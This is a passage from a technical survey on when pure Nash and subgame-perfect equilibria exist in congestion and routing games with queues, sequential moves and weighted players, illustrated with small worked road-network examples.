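# Existence of Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in congestion and routing games with sequential moves and queues

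## Games, equilibria and queues: the concepts needed

A congestion game is a game in which players choose among shared resources, and the cost of a resource depends on who else uses it. Roads and communication links are the standard examples. In a routing game, the resources are the edges of a network, and each player needs a path from an origin to a destination. The oldest versions leave out time, so everyone chooses at once and each driver adds to the traffic on every road of the route for the whole game. In dynamic versions, which include time, players may choose one after another or pick the next road on reaching each junction, and they may have to wait in queues.

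Economists, computer scientists and transport researchers use these games to predict how traffic spreads over a network when nobody directs it. The predicted outcome is an equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own choices. Some dynamic congestion games have no equilibrium, at least when players cannot randomize. A small change in the rules, such as which of two cars goes first when they reach a queue together, can create or eliminate an equilibrium.

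A network with two roads can introduce most of the ideas. A bridge and a ring road both lead from a town to a port. The ring road takes 3 minutes however many drivers use it. The bridge takes 2 minutes for a lone driver, but if two drivers share it, each takes 4 minutes.

### Strategic form and Nash equilibrium

A game in strategic form (many authors write "normal form") consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that assigns every player a cost for every combination of strategies. Such a combination is a strategy profile. The players choose simultaneously and independently. With two drivers the whole game fits in a table, with driver 1's cost first in each cell:

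| | Driver 2: bridge | Driver 2: ring road |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: bridge** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **Driver 1: ring road** | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

A player's best response is a strategy that minimizes their cost, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response. If Cᵢ is the cost of player i and s₋ᵢ denotes the unchanged strategies of everyone else, a profile s is a Nash equilibrium when Cᵢ(s) ≤ Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy s′ᵢ. The table has two such profiles, each with one driver on each road. If both drivers take the same road, whether the bridge or the ring road, either can save a minute by switching to the other road.

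These are equilibria in pure strategies, meaning each driver chooses a road without randomizing. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Suppose each driver tosses a fair coin to choose a road. The bridge then takes 2 or 4 minutes with equal probability, 3 on average, which is the same as the ring road. Neither driver can reduce their average travel time by changing strategy, so this is another Nash equilibrium, although both drivers take the bridge a quarter of the time.

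### Order of play and subgame-perfect equilibrium

The table does not show the order of play. The extensive form does, using a tree. Each branching point belongs to a player, the branches are the choices available there, and each end point gives a cost for every player. A player who has not seen an earlier move may be unable to tell several branching points apart. Those points form an information set, and the player must make the same choice at all of them. In the extensive form, a strategy is a complete plan with one choice for each of the player's information sets, including any that cannot be reached if the player follows the plan.

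Suppose driver 1 leaves first and driver 2 sees driver 1's move before choosing. Driver 1 still has two strategies. Driver 2 has four, because each of driver 2's strategies must specify one of two moves in response to each of driver 1's moves.

| | Always bridge | Always ring road | The road driver 1 did not take | The road driver 1 took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: bridge** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 4, 4 |
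| **Driver 1: ring road** | 3, 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

In the bottom left cell, driver 2 plans to take the bridge whatever driver 1 does, and driver 1 takes the ring road. Driver 1's trip takes 3 minutes and would take 4 on the bridge. Driver 2's trip takes 2 minutes, the shortest time in the table. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on a threat that driver 2 would not carry out. If driver 1 did take the bridge, driver 2 would face 4 minutes there against 3 on the ring road, and would take the ring road. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, makes the same point with a game of the same structure, similar to one that Reinhard Selten used in 1965. Its payoffs to players 1 and 2 (higher is better) are 1 and 3 if player 1 stays out, 0 and 0 if player 1 moves in and player 2 fights, and 3 and 1 if player 1 moves in and player 2 gives way.

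Selten's remedy was the subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE), a profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single branching point, contains everything after it and splits no information set. In the two-road example, an SPE requires driver 2 to take the ring road after seeing driver 1 on the bridge, and the bridge after seeing driver 1 on the ring road. Driver 1 foresees this and takes the bridge, so the costs are 2 and 3. This is the only SPE. Reasoning from the last move to the first in this way is called backward induction. If driver 1 takes the bridge and driver 2 plans to take the ring road whatever driver 1 does, the traffic is the same and the profile is also a Nash equilibrium. It is not subgame-perfect, because driver 2's plan would be a mistake if driver 1 took the ring road.

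Selten first called these equilibria "perfect". He renamed them "subgame perfect" in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, where he also observed that the normal form is not enough to identify them, because the subgames can only be determined from the game tree. If all players choose simultaneously and have no later decisions, the only subgame is the whole game, so SPE and Nash equilibrium coincide.

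### Nash's theorem, and why the question is about pure strategies

Theorem 1 of Nash (1951), *Non-Cooperative Games*, is "Every finite game has an equilibrium point." A finite game has finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, and the equilibrium may be mixed. Nash (1950), *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, had already given a one-page proof using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The 1951 proof needs only Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself leaves at least one point fixed.

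The later proof runs as follows, with costs in place of Nash's payoffs. Take any profile of mixed strategies, and let pᵢ(a) be the probability with which player i uses pure strategy a. Let gᵢ(a) be the saving that player i would make by switching to a outright, or zero if the switch would save nothing. Add each saving to the corresponding probability and rescale, so that the new probability of a is

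(pᵢ(a) + gᵢ(a)) / (1 + sum of all player i's savings).

This recipe is a continuous map on the set of mixed profiles, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some profile unchanged. At that profile, no player can save anything. Each player uses at least one pure strategy that is no better than their average, so its saving is zero. If any other saving of that player were positive, the division would shrink the probability of the zero-saving strategy, and the map would change the profile.

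In the two-road game, the recipe can start with both drivers certain to take the bridge. Switching to the ring road would save each of them 1 minute, so the ring road's new probability is (0 + 1)/(1 + 1), or one half, and so is the bridge's. This is the coin-tossing equilibrium, so applying the recipe again changes nothing. The recipe happens to reach it in one step here, but Nash proved only that a resting point exists, not that repeated steps lead to it.

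Pure profiles are isolated points, so the argument does not apply to them. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Whatever pair they choose, the loser wants to switch, so no pure equilibrium exists. Such games are common. Van Damme cites a calculation by Dresher that a large game with randomly drawn payoffs has at least one pure equilibrium with probability 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent.

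Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium in any routing game with finitely many players and paths. Every finite game in extensive form also has an SPE, van Damme notes, because any equilibrium of a subgame extends to an equilibrium of the whole game. The remaining question is whether there is a pure equilibrium, in which no driver randomizes. When theorists of queueing games write that a game has no equilibrium, they normally mean no pure one. *Routing Games over Time with FIFO policy* (Ismaili, 2017) considers only pure equilibria. A mixed equilibrium can also be an unattractive prediction. On the two roads, each driver who tosses a coin takes 3 minutes on average, whereas in a pure equilibrium one driver takes 3 minutes and the other only 2.

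Nash's original theorem does not cover models with an endless stream of cars, a continuous flow of traffic, or departure times chosen from a continuum. These models need their own existence proofs, even for mixed strategies.

### Atomic and nonatomic congestion games

The simultaneous two-road game is an atomic congestion game. Such a game has finitely many players and a finite set of resources. A pure strategy is a set of resources, which in a road network are the edges of a path. Each resource e has a cost function cₑ, and each of its xₑ users incurs a cost of cₑ(xₑ). A player's total cost is the sum of these costs over the resources in the chosen set. In the two-road game, the bridge has cost function 2x and the ring road has constant cost 3. The cost of using a resource depends only on the number of users, not on who they are or the order in which they arrive. Robert Rosenthal introduced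 these games in 1973 and proved that they always have a pure Nash equilibrium.

In an atomic congestion game, the players are countable and indivisible, so each one's choice changes the costs of the others. In a nonatomic congestion game, the traffic is a continuous mass and each player is an infinitesimal part of it, so one player's switch leaves every load unchanged. This makes the equilibrium condition simpler. For players with the same origin and destination, every route in use has the same cost, and no unused route has a lower cost.

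The difference appears even with two roads. If a flow of total mass 2 replaces the two drivers and the cost functions stay the same, the equilibrium mass on the bridge is 1.5, since 2 × 1.5 = 3, and every trip takes 3 minutes. A load of 1 on the bridge is not an equilibrium for the flow, because a particle on the ring road could reduce its cost from 3 to 2 by switching to the bridge. An atomic driver on the ring road would not switch, because doing so would raise the bridge's cost to 4.

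### The deterministic queue

Congestion games of this sort leave out the fact that a car delays mainly the cars behind it. Most dynamic routing games instead use a queueing model that goes back to William Vickrey's bottleneck model of 1969. Werth, Holzhauser and Krumke studied a version with atomic players and discrete time. Each edge has a fixed transit time and a capacity, which is the maximum number of players it releases per time step. At every time step, players who have just finished their previous edge join the back of the edge's queue. Then the players at the front, up to the capacity, leave the queue and reach the far end of the edge after the transit time. The queue is first in, first out (FIFO), so nobody overtakes in it. It takes up no road space and can grow without limit.

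The bridge is now such an edge, with capacity 1 and transit time 2. Three players reach it at time 0, and a tie-breaking rule puts them in the order 1, 2, 3.

| Player | Time in queue | Starts across | Reaches the far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With capacity 2 they would arrive at times 2, 2 and 3. In general, with capacity c, a player in position k of the queue waits (k − 1)/c steps, rounded down. These totals are the same whether the queue stands at the entrance of the edge, as in Ismaili's model, or at the exit, as in *Dynamic Atomic Congestion Games with Seasonal Flows* (Scarsini, Schröder and Tomala, 2016).

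Suppose the ring road has transit time 3 and enough capacity that nobody waits there, and the three players choose their roads at the start. Player 1 takes the bridge and arrives at time 2. Player 2 arrives at time 3 by either road. Player 3 would arrive at time 4 behind both of them on the bridge, and at time 3 on the ring road. Several pure equilibria exist because player 2 is indifferent, but the arrival times are 2, 3 and 3 in all of them. Player 1 is not delayed when player 2 joins the bridge, whereas in the congestion game both drivers had a delay of 4. The number of users on a road no longer determines each user's delay, so queueing games fall outside the class for which Rosenthal proved existence.

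On a longer route, player i's cost is the sum of transit and waiting times over all the route's edges. Each player's waiting time depends on when the others arrive, which depends on how long they have waited elsewhere. Simulating the traffic forward in time resolves this circular dependence. Ismaili proved that under FIFO with a fixed tie-breaking order, this procedure always gives a unique answer in polynomial time. Without FIFO, the arrival times may not be well defined if each edge has its own ranking of the players and the network contains a cycle of zero length.

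### Who moves when, what they see, and who waits

A modeller must first fix the timing of decisions. On the two roads with the original costs, simultaneous choice has two pure equilibria, so the model doesn't determine which driver gets the bridge. If the drivers choose sequentially, driver 1 gets it in the only SPE. Models with queues allow further variations in timing. In *On the Price of Anarchy in Packet Routing Games with FIFO* (Schmand, Schürenberg and Strehler, 2025), all players start at the origin at time 0, and each player's strategy is a complete path. In the model of Scarsini and colleagues, a new generation of players departs at every time step.

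Players in both models are fixed-path players, who commit to a whole route at the start and cannot revise it. An adaptive player chooses the next edge on reaching each node, after seeing the current state of the network. *Atomic Dynamic Flow Games* (2021) uses the terms "nonadaptive" and "adaptive". Suppose that the bridge and the ring road meet at a junction short of the port. From there, a main street with capacity 1 and transit time 1 leads to the port, and so does a wide back lane with transit time 2. A fixed-path player picks one of four routes. An adaptive player can follow a rule such as "take the main street unless two others are already waiting there". This rule is sensible because the main street takes 3 steps behind two others, while the back lane takes 2.

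What players observe is separate from when they move. Scarsini and colleagues describe players who know the choices of everyone who left before them but commit to a full route on departure. *A Network Game of Dynamic Traffic* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2017) instead defines an adaptive strategy as a function of the entire history, meaning every queue on every edge at every time step so far. Several players may be at the front of different queues at once, and they choose their next edges simultaneously, without seeing each other's current choices. SPE is the natural solution concept for adaptive players, since a strategy must be a best response even in traffic conditions that would never arise in equilibrium.

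FIFO does not specify how to order players who reach a queue at the same moment. Under player priority, a permanent ranking of the players decides. Schmand and colleagues use this rule and let the player with the lower index go first. Under edge priority, each node has a ranking of its incoming edges, and the player from the higher-ranked edge goes first. Cao and colleagues use this rule and divide wider edges into ranked lanes to order players who arrive from the same edge at the same time. They rank players directly only as they enter the network.

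Suppose players 1 and 2 take the bridge, player 3 takes the ring road, and all three continue along the main street. Player 1 passes the junction at time 2 and reaches the port at time 3. Players 2 and 3 reach the junction together at time 3. If player 2 outranks player 3, player 2 reaches the port at time 4 and player 3 at time 5. If instead the ring road outranks the bridge, player 3 arrives at time 4 and player 2 at time 5. Under edge priority, a player's place in a tie depends on the road just travelled, so a different route can change it, while under player priority the ranking of players is the same everywhere. For adaptive players who share a destination, the priority rule alone can determine whether a pure SPE is guaranteed to exist. Cao and colleagues prove that one always exists under edge priority, and they describe a traffic situation with player priority in which there is none.

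## Potential functions and games with fixed travel times

Rosenthal proved that every atomic congestion game has a pure Nash equilibrium by assigning a number to each strategy profile. This number, now called a potential, falls whenever a player lowers their own cost by switching strategies, so a profile that minimizes it is an equilibrium. The method also works for traffic that moves through a network over time, provided that congestion raises the cost of a trip but not its travel time.

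### Rosenthal's potential

For a profile s in which xₑ players use resource e, the potential is

Φ(s) = sum over all resources e of [cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(xₑ)].

Φ is the total the players would pay if they entered the game one at a time and each paid once, on entry, based on the load at that moment. The first user of resource e would pay cₑ(1), the second cₑ(2), and so on. The order of entry does not affect the total, because the payments on e are always cₑ(1) through cₑ(xₑ), whoever makes them.

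Now let player i switch from strategy sᵢ to s′ᵢ. Since the order does not matter, suppose that i enters last, both before and after the switch. Everyone else's payments are then the same in the two cases. Player i finds all the others already in place, so i's entry payment is i's actual cost in the game. Therefore

Φ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − Φ(s) = Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − Cᵢ(s).

There are finitely many profiles, so at least one has the lowest potential. No player can lower their cost by deviating from it, because that would lower the potential further, so this profile is a pure Nash equilibrium. The proof holds for cost functions of any shape, including those that do not increase with the load.

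Suppose three players choose between two roads, where x users pay x each on the first road and 2x each on the second.

| Players on the first road | Cost to each on the first road | Cost to each on the second road | Potential | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | – | 6 | 9 |

With all three on the first road, a player who moves to the second lowers their cost from 3 to 2, and the potential falls from 6 to 5. With two on the first road, nobody gains by moving. A player who left the first road would raise their cost from 2 to 4, and one who joined it would raise theirs from 2 to 3. The potential would rise by the same amounts, to 7 in the first case and 6 in the second.

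The potential differs from the total cost because it changes only by the mover's saving. When one of three players leaves the first road, that player and the two who stay each save 1, so the total cost falls by 3 and the potential falls by 1.

### Potential games and the finite improvement property

In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley generalized Rosenthal's potential function. Milchtaich (2015) describes two versions in *Network Topology and Equilibrium Existence in Weighted Network Congestion Games*. An exact potential, such as Rosenthal's, changes by the same amount as the deviating player's cost. A generalized ordinal potential only has to fall, by any amount, whenever a player lowers their own cost by changing strategy alone. Every finite game with either kind of potential has a pure equilibrium.

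A potential also guarantees that players can reach an equilibrium by trial and error. An improvement path is a sequence of profiles in which one player at a time switches strategy and becomes better off. The potential falls at every step, so no profile can recur, and in a finite game the path must end. It can only end at an equilibrium, where no player can gain by switching. Monderer and Shapley called the finiteness of all improvement paths the finite improvement property and showed that it is equivalent to having a generalized ordinal potential. For the converse, suppose every improvement path is finite, and assign to each profile the length of the longest improvement path that starts there. This length falls with each improving step, so it is a generalized ordinal potential.

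Exact potentials are much rarer. Monderer and Shapley proved that every finite game with an exact potential can be turned into a congestion game with the same costs by renaming its strategies.

An improvement path may be very long. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2004 result of Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar that finding a pure equilibrium of a potential game is PLS-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem of finding a local optimum by step-by-step improvement, and no efficient general method is known. However, an equilibrium can be found quickly if all players share an origin and a destination and costs never fall as loads rise. The method replaces each edge with n parallel edges that carry one player each and cost cₑ(1), cₑ(2), up to cₑ(n). A minimum-cost flow of n players through the new network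 fills the lower-cost copies first, so its cost equals Rosenthal's potential. Standard algorithms find such a flow quickly.

### One copy of each edge per time step

In a static congestion game, a driver who crosses a bridge at dawn adds to the cost of one who crosses at noon. *Competitive Routing over Time* (Hoefer, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2011) removes this defect while keeping a potential function. In its "congestion games with time-dependent costs", each edge has a fixed travel time, regardless of traffic. For each unit of time on an edge, a player incurs a cost that depends on how many players are on it at that moment. This cost is meant to represent risks such as lost packets on a busy wireless link or accidents on a crowded road. Players start at time 0, possibly from different origins, and each commits to a path.

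The reduction to Rosenthal's theorem replaces each edge with a separate resource for every time unit. A player who enters an edge at time 5 and takes 3 time units to cross it uses the copies for times 5, 6 and 7. Since travel times are fixed, a player's path alone determines which copies they use. Each copy's cost depends only on the number of its users, so this is an ordinary congestion game. It has a pure Nash equilibrium, and every sequence of unilateral improvements ends at one.

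For example, suppose a tunnel takes 2 minutes to cross and each driver inside incurs a cost of x per minute when x drivers are inside. Driver 1 enters at minute 0. Driver 2 has a one-minute access road and enters at minute 1. The loads on the tunnel's copies for minutes 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 2 and 1, so each driver's total cost is 3. In the static game, where both would count as present throughout, each driver's cost would be 4. The tunnel contributes 1 + (1 + 2) + 1 = 5 to the potential. If driver 2 takes another route, this contribution falls by 2 + 1 = 3, which equals driver 2's cost in the tunnel.

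A time-expanded network has one copy of every node or edge per time step. It can be enormous, because a travel time of one million takes seven digits to write but needs a million copies. Hoefer and colleagues proved that even computing one player's best response is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Their proof encodes the problem of splitting a list of numbers with sum W into two groups of equal sum. The player passes a series of junctions and at each one chooses between two costless edges, one whose travel time is the next number in the list and one that takes no time. A final edge takes W/2 to cross, and other players occupy it from time 0 to W/2 and again from time W. The player avoids them only by entering at exactly W/2, which requires choosing numbers that add up to W/2.

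If the travel times are moderate and the network has no cycles, a player can find a best response efficiently by working through the time-expanded network. Finding an equilibrium is still PLS-complete. To show this, Hoefer and colleagues turned static games on acyclic networks into timed ones, choosing delays so that all players who pass a junction reach it at the same time. The timed games therefore include these static games as special cases.

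The existence proof depends on fixed travel times. If players can delay each other, as in a FIFO queue, one player's change of route may affect which copies the others use, and Rosenthal's sum then no longer changes by the same amount as that player's cost.

### Players who choose their route step by step

In Hoefer and colleagues' model, each player follows a fixed path. *Dynamic network congestion games* (Bertrand, Markey and colleagues, 2020) keeps time-dependent costs but lets players base each move on everything that has happened so far. All n players start at the same node and want to reach the same target. In each round, every player who is still travelling chooses an edge out of their current node, at the same time as the others, and crosses it in that round. Each incurs a whole-number cost that depends on how many players use the edge in that round and never falls as that number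 rises. A player who never reaches the target has infinite cost.

In one example, two players use the same last edge, but one reaches it a round later because its route is longer. Each player's cost on that edge is 4, whereas in a static game it would be 8.

Waiting can lower a player's cost in this model. Suppose two players are at a junction where the only street to the target costs 10x when x players take it at the same time, and a loop back to the junction takes one round and costs 1. If both take the street at once, each has a cost of 20. If one goes round the loop first, that player's cost is 11. Paths may therefore contain cycles and have no preset limit on their length, so the set of possible paths is infinite and Rosenthal's theorem does not apply directly.

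Bertrand and colleagues first considered profiles of fixed paths, which they call "blind" strategies. Their potential is Rosenthal's sum with a further sum over rounds:

ψ = sum over rounds j and edges e of [cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(load on e in round j)].

When a player switches paths, ψ changes by exactly as much as that player's cost, for the same reason as before. Because costs are whole numbers, each improvement lowers ψ by at least 1, and ψ cannot fall below zero. So if players take turns switching to a best response, the process must stop, even though there are infinitely many paths.

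A player's best response is also easy to compute here. The other players' paths fix the loads in every round, so the player only needs to find a minimum-cost path through a time-expanded network. Once the others have arrived, the player travels alone and needs at most as many more rounds as the network has nodes. The problem is easier than in the model of Hoefer and colleagues because every edge takes one round, which rules out the very long travel times used in their hardness proof.

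The resulting profile is an equilibrium among fixed paths, and no player can gain by deviating to an adaptive strategy either. The other players follow their fixed paths whatever the deviator does, so any adaptive strategy leads along one particular path, which the deviator could have chosen from the start at the same cost. Every fixed-path equilibrium is therefore also a Nash equilibrium of the adaptive game, and every dynamic network congestion game has a pure Nash equilibrium.

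The adaptive game can have further Nash equilibria, some of them cheaper in total. Bertrand and colleagues show this with three players and a network that has an upper and a lower route of four edges each. If x players use an edge in the same round, the costs to each of them are as follows:

- On the upper route, the first edge costs 2x, the second costs 3, and the last two together cost 2x + 3.
- On the lower route, the four edges cost 3x, x, 2x and 2x.
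- An early link, at cost x, leads from the end of the first upper edge to the start of the third lower edge.
- A late link, at cost 3, leads from the end of the second upper edge to the start of the last lower edge.

Players 1 and 2 take the upper route and player 3 takes the lower one. Players 1 and 2 also respond to each other's moves. If one starts on the lower route, the other will take the early link. If one takes the early link, the other will take the late link a round later. In both cases all three players end up on the last lower edge together, where each has a cost of 6.

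| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total cost | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players 1 and 2 on the upper route, player 3 on the lower | 14 | 14 | 8 | 36 | 32 |
| Player 1 takes the early link, player 2 does not react | 13 | 12 | 12 | 37 | 31 |
| Player 1 takes the early link, player 2 reacts with the late link | 15 | 16 | 14 | 45 | 35 |

Among fixed paths, the first row is not an equilibrium, because player 1 can reduce their cost to 13 by taking the early link. If player 2 reacts, player 1's cost after that move is 15 instead. Player 1 also gains nothing by starting on the lower route, which would cost 20, or by taking the late link, which costs 14. The same is true of player 2, and player 3's cost would be at least 11 on any other route. The profile with reactions is therefore a Nash equilibrium, with total cost 36. The lowest-cost equilibrium in fixed paths is the second row, with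 total cost 37.

### Unequal players

Rosenthal's argument also requires that every user of an edge adds the same amount to its load and faces the same cost. In a weighted congestion game, a lorry may count as two cars, and the cost of an edge depends on the total weight on it. If players enter one at a time, the sum of the costs they face on entry then depends on their order. On an edge with cost function (9/8)x², the sum for players of weight 1 and 2 is 11.25 if the lighter one enters first and 14.625 if the heavier one does. The argument can therefore no longer treat any deviating player as the last to enter without changing the sum.

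This does more than spoil the proof, because some weighted games have no pure equilibrium at all. Milchtaich gives an example with two players, of weights 1 and 2, who travel from the same origin to the same destination. Two junctions, north and south, lie between them. If x is the total weight on a road, the roads cost:

- (9/8)x² from the origin to the north junction, and 32 from there to the destination
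- 27 from the origin to the south junction, and 5x from there to the destination
- 15x from the north junction to the south junction
- 31x for a direct road from the origin to the destination.

Player 1's best response is always either the direct road or a zigzag through the north and then the south junction. Player 2's is always either the northern route or the southern route. That leaves four profiles to check, with player 1's cost first in each cell:

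| | Player 2: north | Player 2: south |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: zigzag** | 30.125, 42.125 | 31.125, 42 |
| **Player 1: direct** | 31, 36.5 | 31, 37 |

If player 1 takes the zigzag, player 2 prefers the southern route. Player 1 then prefers the direct road, which makes player 2 prefer the northern route, and player 1 returns to the zigzag. As in matching pennies, one player always wants to switch. Lowering the coefficient 9/8 slightly, to 10/9, makes player 2 indifferent between north and south when player 1 takes the zigzag, and the top left cell becomes an equilibrium.

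The same table arises from two players of equal weight with player-specific costs. A player alone on a road has the same cost as in the weighted game, and when both share a road, each has the old joint cost. Rosenthal's sum fails here because the first user's cost depends on who that user is. Fixed travel times do not help in either version. Adding zero-cost stretches of road can make both players reach each junction at the same moment, whichever route they take, so the example also works in a game with time-dependent costs.

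Milchtaich had already shown that every finite game can be represented as a weighted network congestion game, and also as one with player-specific costs. Both classes therefore include games with no pure equilibrium, such as matching pennies, so no other method can prove that a pure equilibrium always exists in either class.

Weighted players still always have a pure equilibrium if the network consists only of parallel roads. When a player lowers their cost by switching roads, only the players already on the new road can be worse off. Their cost now equals the mover's new cost, which is lower than the mover's old cost. If we list all players' costs from highest to lowest and compare two lists at the first place where they differ, every improving switch makes the list smaller. The list is therefore a potential, though not an exact one.

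Few other networks guarantee that every improvement path ends. Milchtaich's example has two pairs of parallel roads in series and two players, with weights 1 and 2. The cost of using a road with total weight x is √x in the first pair and 0.35x in the second. The game has four pure equilibria, in which the players share no road. The players can also keep taking turns to improve forever, with the heavier always following the lighter, so a game can have pure equilibria without having a potential.

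Milchtaich identified all the networks on which every weighted game has a pure equilibrium, even when the game bars some players from some roads. Apart from parallel roads, these are essentially a few small networks made from three parallel roads by moving one or both end points of one road, and chains of such networks. The example without an equilibrium would be on this list if it had no direct road. For networks in general, deciding whether a weighted game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, even with two players.

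### Why the potential gives Nash equilibria but not subgame-perfect ones

The adaptive equilibrium with total cost 36 depends on a threat that player 2 would rather not carry out. Once player 1 has taken the early link, player 2 can stay on the upper route for a total of 12 or take the late link for a total of 16, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one.

Fixed-path equilibria have the opposite defect, since their players never react. For example, the sequential two-road game has a Nash equilibrium in which driver 1 takes the ring road because driver 2 takes the bridge whatever driver 1 does. This equilibrium has the lowest possible potential, 5, but it is not subgame-perfect.

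Minimizing the potential afresh in each subgame does not repair this. Driver 2 would then always take the road driver 1 did not take, so driver 1 would prefer the bridge to the ring road. An equilibrium chosen for the whole game may therefore be inconsistent with the equilibria chosen for its subgames.

The potential also breaks down as a measure of deviations. In the three-player example, player 1's move to the early link raises player 1's cost by 1 if player 2 reacts, while ψ rises by 3. Two players have changed path, and ψ registers both changes. No other formula can restore an exact potential in general, as four changes of plan in the sequential two-road game show:

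1. Driver 2 plans to take the bridge whatever happens, and driver 1 moves from the bridge to the ring road. Driver 1's cost falls by 1.
2. Driver 2 changes to the plan "take the road driver 1 did not take". Driver 2 still takes the bridge, so the cost does not change.
3. Driver 1 moves back to the bridge, and driver 2's new plan leads to the ring road. Driver 1's cost falls by 1.
4. Driver 2 returns to the plan of always taking the bridge. Driver 2's cost rises by 1.

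The drivers are back to their original strategies, so the changes in an exact potential would have to add up to zero, but they add up to −1. The sequential version of the game therefore has no exact potential, although the simultaneous version has one.

If there were an exact potential, it would guarantee pure equilibria that meet stronger conditions than Nash equilibrium. Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria in games where players choose every strategy with at least some small probability, as if by mistake. Myerson's proper equilibrium adds that players make costlier mistakes less often. In recent work, Anagnostides and colleagues show that every finite game with an exact potential has pure equilibria of both kinds. Averaging over the mistakes preserves the equality between changes in cost and changes in potential, so best responses still lead to an equilibrium.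 They represent the probability of a mistake by a symbol that stands for an arbitrarily small positive number, and follow best responses until no player can improve.

Finding such an equilibrium is PLS-complete, as is finding a pure Nash equilibrium. There is an efficient algorithm for finding perfect equilibria in network congestion games where all players share an origin and a destination. Checking whether a given profile is perfect is NP-hard, even with three players who have the same payoffs.

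Anagnostides and colleagues extend the result on perfect equilibria to extensive-form games, using a refinement that implies subgame perfection. An extensive-form game with an exact potential over complete plans therefore has a pure SPE. The sequential two-road game shows that congestion games with adaptive players need not have such a potential. For dynamic network congestion games, Bertrand and colleagues prove that a pure Nash equilibrium always exists, but for SPE they give only a procedure for deciding whether a given game has one.

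## Players who choose one after another

Every finite game in which players move one at a time and see all the earlier moves has a pure SPE, whereas one may not exist if several adaptive players move at once. Backward induction proves this existence result for costs of any form. It is harder to tell whether the resulting choices are also a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and how high their cost is to the players as a group.

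### Kuhn's theorem

A game has perfect information if players move one at a time and know every earlier move, so that each information set is a single branching point. Chess is an example. He and Sun (2020) trace backward induction in such games to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that every finite game of perfect information has a pure SPE.

The proof is by induction on the length of the game. In a game with a single move, the player picks an option with the lowest cost, and this is an SPE. For a longer game in which player i moves first, suppose that every shorter game has a pure SPE. Each of i's options leads to a shorter game. Once we fix a pure SPE for each of these games, every option has a definite cost for i, and i takes an option with the lowest cost.

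The combined profile is an SPE in each of the shorter games, so only the whole game remains to be checked. For a player other than i, only the shorter game that i has chosen matters, and that player's strategy is already a best response there. Player i cannot gain by deviating at the first move, at later moves or at both, because after any first move i can do no better than follow the SPE of the game it leads to, and i has already chosen the first move with the lowest resulting cost.

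In a sequential congestion game, players choose their routes in a fixed order, and each player's cost depends on the final loads, including congestion caused by later players. With finitely many players and routes, the game tree is finite, so a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium exists by Kuhn's theorem, even if players have different weights. For instance, the weighted game with a zigzag and a direct road has no pure Nash equilibrium if both players choose simultaneously. Suppose player 1 chooses first. Player 1's cost on the zigzag would be 31.125, because player 2 would respond with the southern route. The cost on the direct road is 31, so player 1 takes it, and player 2 takes the northern route. Player 1 would now prefer the zigzag, at a cost of 30.125, but can no longer switch.

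Backward induction can also compute a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but the game tree grows quickly as players are added. With ten players and three roads, the last player's strategy must specify a road for each of 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations of earlier choices.

### Ties and multiple outcomes

An SPE outcome is the combination of routes that players actually take when they all follow an SPE. A game can have several SPE outcomes. This happens, for example, when two players choose in turn between resource r, where each user's delay equals the number of users, and resource s, where the delay is always 2.

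| Player 1 takes | Player 2's cost on r | Player 2's cost on s | Player 1's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 2 | 2 | 2 if player 2 takes r, 1 if player 2 takes s |
| s | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If player 1 takes s, player 2 takes r. If player 1 takes r, player 2 is indifferent, so an SPE may specify either reply. When that reply is s, player 1 takes r because its cost there is only 1, and the outcome is (r, s). When the reply is r, player 1's cost is 2 on either resource, so (r, r) and (s, r) are both SPE outcomes. The total cost is 4 in (r, r) and 3 in the other two outcomes.

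This multiplicity comes entirely from ties. If s cost 2.1, the only SPE outcome would be (r, r), and if it cost 1.9, the only one would be (r, s).

All three outcomes are also Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. In the weighted game, no outcome of sequential play can be a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and even in ordinary congestion games sequential play may lead to an outcome that is not one.

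### Milchtaich's theorem on crowding games

In a crowding game, each player picks exactly one resource from a common set, such as one of several parallel roads. The cost of a resource never falls as its number of users rises, but it may differ from player to player. Milchtaich (1998), in *Crowding Games are Sequentially Solvable*, proved that every crowding game is sequentially solvable, meaning that for every order of the players, the sequential-move version has at least one pure SPE whose outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

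It follows that every crowding game has a pure Nash equilibrium, although player-specific costs generally rule out a potential.

The proof depends on the following lemma about how later players react. Assume for now that there are no ties. Suppose the first player switches from resource a to resource b, and all later players choose their moves by backward induction. Then the final number of users rises on at most one resource, by at most one user, and that resource is not a. In the game with a bridge and a ring road, for example, driver 2 always takes the road that driver 1 leaves free, so driver 1's switch does not change the final loads.

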